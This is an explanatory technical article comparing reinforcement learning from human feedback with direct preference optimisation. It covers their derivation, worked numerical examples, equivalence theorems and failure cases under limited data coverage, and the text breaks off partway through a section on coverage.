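# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation: what each method optimises

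## How human comparisons are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a language model on people's choices between two answers. Both start from a model that learned to write fluent text in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Predicting how a web page continues is a different task from answering a question well, and a model with only this training often makes things up or ignores what the user asked for. So developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to give answers more like the ones they pick.

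RLHF first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people choose. It then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices.

### Where the two methods came from

RLHF in its modern form began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a software agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip they preferred. With about an hour of a person's time, they taught an agent to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a hand-written scoring rule.

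Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and trained it to continue passages in a given style and to summarise text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models to summarise Reddit posts and kept much closer contact with the labellers, the people hired to make the choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the broad mix of requests that people were typing into OpenAI's models, which produced InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

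Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO a year later in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tested it on models of up to six billion parameters. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that practitioners took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made it work.

### Why people compare answers

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to score answers consistently on a fine-grained scale, such as 1 to 10. Their tests on synthetic tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores, even though scores appear more informative. Christiano and colleagues had the same experience in some of their domains.

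People could instead write the ideal answers themselves. RLHF uses some answers of this kind, but they are slow and expensive to produce. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities like politeness and tone are hard to define through a single correct answer. Most people can tell which of two replies is ruder even if they can't write a perfect reply.

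Each such choice is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the answer the person preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on the answers of many language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and included advice to check a recent source, since political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. The label records only that preference, not whether the correct name or the cautious tone was the reason for it, or how close the decision was.

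Collecting pairs one at a time wastes effort because the labeller has to reread the prompt for every choice. Ziegler's labellers therefore picked the best of four answers. Ouyang's ranked four to nine answers, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

People also disagree about which answer is better. The labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a method that treated every label as correct would often be wrong.

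### The Bradley–Terry model

Both methods deal with this by treating a choice as a matter of probability. They assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The logistic function, $\sigma$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, people prefer each answer 50% of the time. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, people prefer it 73% of the time. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game in much the same way.

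The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so no amount of comparison data can determine an answer's absolute score. DPO depends on this property.

The model makes fairly strong assumptions about people. It gives each answer a single score that applies to everyone who might judge it. It also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two answers' scores grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of real labellers, so they added an assumed 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

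### RLHF, step by step

InstructGPT makes a good worked example, because Ouyang and colleagues published the details.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on examples to imitate. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was then trained on about 13,000 prompts with their answers. The resulting model already does a passable job, and it is the starting point for all the later steps.

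Labellers then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The answers came from the team's own models, mostly the supervised ones. The team split the rankings into pairs of answers.

The third step fits the reward model. This is a copy of a supervised model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score for the whole answer. Training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one:

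$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the person's actual choice. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training to reduce the average loss over many thousands of pairs produces scores that predict people's choices, including choices about answers that no labeller has seen, though not necessarily well.

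The next stage, reinforcement learning, does not involve the labellers. The team used another 31,000 prompts, without labels. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this setting, researchers call the language model the policy, written $\pi$. The policy is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

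Reinforcement learning is necessary because text is made of discrete tokens, and ordinary training cannot pass gradients from the score back through the sampled tokens. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO also uses another network, the value function, to estimate the expected score, which makes the updates less noisy.

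### The KL penalty

Left to chase the score alone, the policy would drift towards answers unlike anything in the comparison data, where the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving. It keeps a frozen copy of the supervised model, called the reference policy and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts a penalty from each answer's score:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

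Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer, $R$ is what remains of it after the penalty, and the fraction divides the policy's probability of giving that answer by the reference policy's. Suppose the policy has become twice as likely as the reference policy to give a certain answer. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so that answer costs 0.69 times β. The average of this log-ratio over the answers that the policy itself gives is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two agree exactly. The number β sets the price: a large β holds the policy close to where it started, and a small one lets it go a long way for a slightly better score. Written out in full, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that achieves

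$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

So even in theory, RLHF optimises for a compromise between the reward model's score and similarity to the supervised model, rather than for the answer people like best.

Stiennon and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty, that it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation.

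In practice, training runs depart from the formula. PPO alone made InstructGPT worse at some standard language benchmarks, so the final version's training also included ordinary pretraining text. Ziegler's team sometimes adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen value.

A team can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and refitting the reward model. Ziegler's team trained policies with and without these ongoing updates to the reward model. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with updates 71% of the time, but on the simpler style tasks the updates made no real difference.

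### A DPO run

DPO needs only a dataset of preference pairs, the language model to train, and a frozen copy of that model to serve as the reference policy. The language model does not generate answers during training.

For each pair, the program computes the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference policy. It then calculates an implicit reward for each answer, which is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. DPO uses this quantity as the score, although RLHF subtracts it as a penalty. DPO then applies the same loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with the implicit rewards in place of the reward model's outputs, and updates the language model to reduce the loss. The penalty can serve as a score because of a proof that, under certain assumptions, both methods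 have the same best policy.

The loss takes only a few lines of code. Because the reference policy never changes, a single pass over the data before training can produce its two numbers for each comparison. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, says this halves peak memory. As before, larger values of β keep the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment.

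In the standard method, the reference policy generates both answers in each pair and people label them. In practice, developers would rather reuse a public dataset, whose answers may come from a different model. One of Rafailov's experiments used 170,000 dialogues released by the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two answers from a large model of unknown identity. No supervised version of that model was available to act as the reference, so the team first trained an ordinary model to imitate the preferred answers and used it as a substitute. This brings the reference policy closer to the data but can't make the two match.

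### What changes between the methods

Some authors use "RLHF" to cover both methods. Lambert presents DPO as a way of solving the RLHF problem, and Liu and colleagues survey the two methods as "two-stage" and "one-stage" forms of RLHF. This usage is defensible because both methods learn from human feedback and share an objective in theory, but DPO involves no reinforcement learning, and sharing a name makes the methods awkward to compare. From here on, RLHF means only the two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. DPO means training on fixed pairs without a separate reward model.

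A developer who switches from RLHF to DPO changes three things at once:

| | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the scores | A separate reward model | The policy's own probabilities, set against the reference policy's |
| Answers used to train the policy | Fresh ones, which the policy writes as it changes | Fixed ones, already in the dataset |
| How the policy is updated | Reinforcement learning, usually PPO | A classification loss on pairs |

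In RLHF, the reward model can score new answers without new human labels. This let InstructGPT's policy train on its own new answers throughout the second stage, after the labellers had finished, and on prompts that nobody had labelled. DPO in its basic form cannot use such prompts.

If a model trained with RLHF beats one trained with DPO, any of the three differences could be responsible, but they can be separated. In online DPO, the policy generates two new answers, a reward model or some other judge picks the better one, and the policy is trained on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Comparing online DPO with plain DPO therefore keeps the loss the same and changes where the answers and their labels come from.

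## Derivation: why both methods have the same solution on paper

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective. They wrote down a formula for the policy that RLHF would reach if its second stage worked perfectly, rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy, and substituted the result into the loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model. The algebra is exact, so if the two methods produce different models in practice, at least one of its assumptions must have failed.

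### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt at a time, so that the prompt can drop out of the notation. RLHF's second stage looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\,r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

This is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, written as a single average over the policy's own answers. Suppose for now that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, and not only one that a particular network can produce. Then there is a formula for the best policy:

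$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. That total, $Z$, is called the partition function. A large β keeps the factor close to 1 for every answer, so the policy stays close to the reference policy.

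Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier research on reinforcement learning, some of it from 2007. The proof is short. Take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Now substitute this for $r(y)$ in the objective. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

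Training cannot change $\beta\log Z$, which depends only on the reward, the reference policy and $\beta$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ reaches its maximum exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and that β is 1. The reference policy favours A, the answer with the lowest reward.

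| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best policy's probability | Log of best ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z$, about 2.793, and dividing each entry by 2.793 gives the best policy.

The best policy gives C only 53% of the time, even though C has the highest reward, because giving C more often would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the expected reward. A policy that always gave C would have an expected reward of 2 and a KL penalty of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, for a net value of 0.39. The untrained reference policy has a higher net value of 0.7, since it has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty. The best policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net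 value of 1.03. Halving β to 0.5 would raise C's share to 80%, and doubling it to 2 would cut it to 35%.

With three answers, this can be done on a calculator. But $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{235}$ different answers of 50 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling answers from the policy, which PPO then adjusts slightly towards $\pi^*$ without computing $\pi^*$. DPO is set up so that $Z$ cancels.

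### From the policy back to the reward

DPO relies on solving this formula for the reward. An answer's reward equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. If we had the best policy, we could therefore calculate the rewards from these ratios, except for that shared term.

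The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the constant doesn't matter. In the example, the difference between C and B is

$$\log\frac{0.529}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.292}{0.3} = 0.973 - (-0.027) = 1$$

which is the true difference, recovered from probabilities alone. The cancellation works because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. $Z$ varies from prompt to prompt, and it would not cancel between answers to different prompts.

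Putting the rearranged formula into the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a person prefers one answer to another, with no reward model anywhere in it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\Big)$$

Of course, nobody has $\pi^*$ at the start, because nobody has the true rewards. What a developer has is a record of people's choices. The equation turns the search for $\pi^*$ into an ordinary fitting problem: adjust a policy $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for the network's weights, until the right-hand side predicts those choices as well as possible. That is the DPO loss:

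$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two answers under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry.

Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, since such functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy. They proved that requiring rewards to take this form doesn't exclude any family of equivalent rewards. As long as β is positive and the reference policy gives every answer some probability, each family contains exactly one member that fits the form. In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (100, 101, 102) and (−1.027,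 −0.027, 0.973) belong to one family, and DPO uses the last.

### The same policy minimises the DPO loss

It remains to check that fitting people's choices really does lead to the policy in the table. Suppose people compare B and C an unlimited number of times. Their true rewards differ by 1, so people choose C in 73.1% of comparisons and B in the other 26.9%. If $m$ is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for C and B, the average loss is

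$$-\,0.731\,\log\sigma(m) \;-\; 0.269\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.582 when $m$ is exactly 1, where the predicted rate of choosing C matches the real one. When $m$ is 2, the loss rises to 0.665 because the policy overestimates the rate of choosing C, which increases the loss for the 26.9% of people who chose B.

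The same reasoning gives a gap of 1 between A and B and a gap of 2 between A and C. Each answer's probability must therefore equal its entry in the table's fourth column times a common number. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so that number is 1/2.793. DPO arrives at (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) without computing $Z$ because a language model's probabilities always add up to 1.

The gap of 1 depends on the unlimited supply of comparisons. If the dataset held a single comparison of B and C, it would contain no choices in the other direction to hold the gap at 1, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

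### How each method moves the policy

Two methods with the same destination can still take different routes. The gradient shows the route, because it gives the direction in which each training step moves the network's weights. RLHF climbs its objective in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

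and DPO descends its loss in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l) - \hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In both methods, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the change to the weights that makes answer $y$ more likely. They differ in which answers they apply it to and how strongly.

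In RLHF the policy samples the answers itself, and each answer's weight is its reward after the penalty. At the start of the example, the penalised rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their average under the reference policy is 0.7. Subtracting this average from every weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged. (PPO's value function estimates the average.) Training therefore pushes A down with a weight of −0.7 and pushes B and C up with weights of 0.3 and 1.3. As C becomes more likely, its penalty grows. At the best policy, all three answers have the same penalised reward, 1.027, so the expected gradient is zero.

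DPO takes its answers from the dataset. Each pair pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight that depends on how badly the implicit reward ranks them. At the start, every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 for a pair the policy ranks correctly by a margin of 3 and rises to 0.95 for one it ranks wrongly by the same margin. At the solution, individual pairs still push the policy, but their effects cancel out. Among comparisons of B and C, the 73.1% that favour C each have a weight of 0.269, and the 26.9% that favour B each have a weight of 0.731.

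The weighting matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder, unweighted method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. A model trained this way to summarise Reddit posts produced long runs of the word "when". They attributed this to lowering the rejected answers' probability without restraint.

Before they reach a solution, the two methods optimise different things. RLHF increases the expected score, after the penalty, of the answers the policy currently gives. DPO increases the likelihood of the recorded human choices between answers in the dataset. An answer that appears in no pair has no term of its own in the DPO loss, so its probability changes only as a side effect of changes to other answers. In RLHF, the policy can sample that answer and the reward model will score it, though the score may be inaccurate.

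The role of the KL penalty also differs. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, stress that DPO enforces it only at the optimum, not during training. The DPO loss has no term that measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy overall, and β appears only as a multiplier on the implicit rewards. Every policy is the exact RLHF solution for its own implicit reward, so the policy is always optimal for some reward during DPO training, and training changes that reward. RLHF's second stage keeps the reward fixed and moves the policy closer to the optimum for it. Stopping RLHF early therefore gives a partial solution to the problem the developer set, while stopping DPO early gives an exact solution to a problem with different rewards.

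### What the equivalence theorems prove

The derivation so far assumed that the policy could be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows when the equivalence still holds under this limit. Here, $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the language model can represent, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent. Both theorems set β to 1.

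Their Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference policy. In place of the KL penalty it uses a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its answers. The implicit reward of an answer is then simply the log of its probability. The theorem's main condition is that $\mathcal{R}$ contains exactly the rewards that policies in $\Pi$ can express in this way. Under that condition, fitting the policy directly to people's choices gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it:

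$$\hat\pi_{\text{direct}} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] + \mathrm{H}(\pi)$$

where $\hat r$ is the fitted reward model and $\mathrm{H}$ is the entropy. The proof is almost an anticlimax. Both fits minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same minimum, and the fitted reward is the log-probability of the directly fitted policy. The ideal policy for a reward is now proportional to the exponential of that reward. The exponential of a log-probability is the probability itself. So the reinforcement learning stage, carried out perfectly, hands back the policy that the direct method had already found.

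Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy and the KL penalty, and concludes that DPO and RLHF have the same solution:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this version, the sets must match and $\Pi$ must also contain the policies that minimise the loss over all conceivable policies, both with the reference policy and without it. The extra condition is needed because DPO's solution is the reference-free solution multiplied by the reference policy's probabilities, then rescaled. A network might be able to represent the reference-free solution and the reference policy but not their product.

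### The assumptions, and what each is for

Put together, the claim that RLHF and DPO both arrive at the policy people's preferences call for depends on the following:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and the networks are flexible enough to represent the solution.
- The comparisons cover all the answers that the policy might give.
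- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- Both methods use the same comparisons, the same β and the same reference policy, which gives every answer a probability above zero.

Some of these assumptions are needed for the two methods to reach the same policy, while others, including Bradley–Terry, are needed only for that policy to be the right one. Swamy and colleagues concede that Bradley–Terry is not a reasonable assumption once a dataset pools the choices of many people. But *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that DPO and RLHF still coincide when people want different things, provided the models are unrestricted and the values of β are equal. Because both methods use the same Bradley–Terry loss, they reach the same policy, but it is not the one that would maximise people's average satisfaction.

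Swamy and colleagues show that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies, however few comparisons there are and whatever answers those comparisons leave out. When coverage is poor, though, that set can contain many very different policies, and the theorems give no reason to expect two training runs to reach the same one.

Starting the reward model from a copy of the language model makes it more plausible that the two sets match, but doesn't guarantee it, and does nothing to ensure that either set is large enough. Exact optimisation is also an idealisation, since Liu and colleagues describe PPO as solving RLHF's objective only approximately. The reference policy meets its requirement only because a language model gives every possible token some probability, however tiny. Raheja and Pochhi warn that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers that the reference policy almost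 never gives.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a further condition, that RLHF's best policy must itself rank the answers people prefer above the ones they reject. This condition can easily fail. In the three-answer example with β raised to 5, the penalty for leaving the reference policy is so heavy that the best policy gives A, the answer people like least, 43% of the time, B 31% and C 26%, the reverse of people's preferences. For cases like this, the paper's proof constructs a policy with a lower DPO loss than RLHF's solution. But no such policy exists with unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons. The implicit rewards of A, B and C are still exactly 1 apart at β = 5, so RLHF's solution still predicts people's choices perfectly and minimises the DPO loss. Both methods therefore have the same solution here, even though the condition fails.

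## Theory: what a fixed set of comparisons leaves undetermined

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio between its probabilities for the two answers in each pair. An answer that appears in no pair can therefore have any probability without changing the loss, provided the probabilities of all other answers are scaled by the same factor to keep the total at one.

In the three-answer example, suppose people compare B and C an unlimited number of times but never compare A with anything. With β at 1, minimising the loss makes C's probability 1.81 times B's but leaves A's probability undetermined. The ideal policy, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), has this ratio, but so does (0.9, 0.036, 0.064), which gives A, the answer people like least, nine times out of ten. Both policies have the lowest possible loss, 0.582.

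RLHF's reward model has the same problem. Comparisons of B and C fix the gap between their scores at 1 point but don't determine A's score. A reward model that happened to score A at 3.72, with B at 1 and C at 2, would lead RLHF to the same bad policy. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that the best-fitting reward function is unique once one answer's reward is known, but here knowing B's reward would determine only C's, not A's.

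So both methods have to extrapolate to answers that nobody compared. They differ in how they extrapolate and in what limits the damage from errors.

### A counterexample with one comparison

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, built an example in which DPO can go wrong in a way that RLHF can't. The reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which a person preferred the first answer to the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for the first two answers, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

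$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

This reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$. The formula does not include the third answer's probability.

| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | infinite |
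| The RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

RLHF cannot produce the policy in the second row. Its best policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, so any response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies RLHF can reach are only some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

The proof by Swamy and colleagues that the two sets are the same requires the reference policy to give every answer a nonzero probability, so it doesn't cover this example. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines the DPO objective so that any policy giving an answer the reference never gives counts as infinitely bad, which rules the example out.

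Real language models don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero either. If the reference policy gave the third answer a probability of one in a million, a reward model that scored it about 15.3β above the first would bring RLHF very close to the bad policy. With β at 0.1, that is only 1.5 points, the gap between two answers that people choose 82% and 18% of the time. The example is therefore better evidence that the DPO loss doesn't depend on the third answer than that RLHF can't make the same mistake.

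### When every label agrees

In the same example, the loss reaches its minimum only when the rejected answer's probability is zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to unanimous labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that wins every time must have an infinitely higher reward than the answer it beats. The KL penalty is finite for any fixed β, so the infinite reward gap outweighs it.

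DPO training approaches this limit gradually. The loss on a unanimous pair falls to 0.007 when the gap between the implicit rewards reaches 5. For that to happen, the log of the policy's probability ratio between the two responses must move 5 away from the reference policy's when β is 1, and 50 away when β is 0.1. The policy moves more slowly with a larger β, but it still keeps moving.

This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three answers with one comparison per pair, all consistent with a single ranking. For every β they tried, DPO converged on always giving the top answer. They also warn that DPO pushes the probability of an answer towards zero if it never wins a comparison. Such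 answers should be common in real data, where most answers appear only once or twice.

The ideal gap between scores is also infinite for a reward model fitted to the same labels. In practice, they argue, reward models underfit, so the scores stay finite, and developers often regularise them further. Suppose all labellers prefer the same response in a pair, the reference policy produces both responses equally often, and the reward model stops at a gap of 3. RLHF's best policy then gives the preferred response 95% of the time at β = 1 and 57% at β = 10, so β again controls how close the policy stays to the reference. This argument rests on how people usually train reward models and is not a theorem. Stopping DPO early offers some of the same protection.

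Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which starts from a different objective. When Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds that an answer beats a rival. On that scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO instead maximises the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1, with the usual KL penalty. The loss on each pair becomes

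$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The squared term penalises any gap between the implicit rewards that is above or below 1/2, so training moves the gap towards that finite value. Suppose there are two answers, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and every label prefers the same one. IPO's solution then produces the preferred answer 99% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, while DPO's produces it 100% of the time at all three values.

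The finite target has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for a narrow preference and an overwhelming one. This is true when each pair has one label. With many labels for the same pair, disagreement lowers the target. If 73% of people prefer the winner, the best gap is 0.23 instead of 0.5. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) adds that the gap may be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking of the two answers. If the reference gives the rejected answer ten times as often as the preferred one and β is 0.5, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected answer 3.7 times as often. But RLHF with a large β can have the same problem, and any penalty strong enough to restrain the policy will sometimes prevent a change people wanted.

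IPO also does not constrain the probabilities of answers missing from the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that limiting the ratio between two answers' probabilities does not limit how far either one moves from the reference policy. An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives a case with three answers, all equally likely under the reference policy, where people compare only the first two. IPO then has infinitely many solutions. With unanimous labels and β = 1, one solution gives the three answers probabilities of 0.062, 0.038 and 0.9. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the comparisons and the reference policy cover the same answers, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that both cover every answer.

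### Solutions that abandon the preferred answers

The problem is worse when a dataset both leaves out answers and has unanimous labels. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair, and a model with a separate adjustable parameter for every answer. They prove that training approaches the minimum DPO loss if and only if the rejected answers' total probability goes to zero and every preferred answer keeps some probability, however small. The policy can therefore give almost all its probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Unlike the example by Xu and colleagues, this result holds when the reference policy gives every answer some probability. A larger β again delays the outcome without changing it.

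No real network has a separate parameter for every answer. But Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumption is more realistic than it looks, because most pairs have only one or a few labels and the models have billions of parameters.

They also study a much more limited model, which ignores word order and gives each word one probability wherever it occurs. Suppose the preferred answer is "the food was good" and the rejected one is "the food was bad". DPO raises the weight on "good" and lowers the weight on "bad", but leaves the other weights unchanged because those words appear equally often in both answers. As "good" becomes more likely, "the", "food" and "was" become less likely, and the preferred answer contains those words too. Eventually the preferred answer becomes less and less likely, and the model mostly writes "good good good good". This happens faster when the two answers are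 more alike. Preferred answers also lose probability in real DPO runs, though a real model can distinguish two sentences in many more ways.

Both results describe where the loss is lowest. A developer can stop training long before that point, so the results don't predict how bad a particular run will be.

### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask what data each method needs for a guarantee. They assume the reference policy generates the answers in the dataset, and measure coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's. Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant $C$ for every policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

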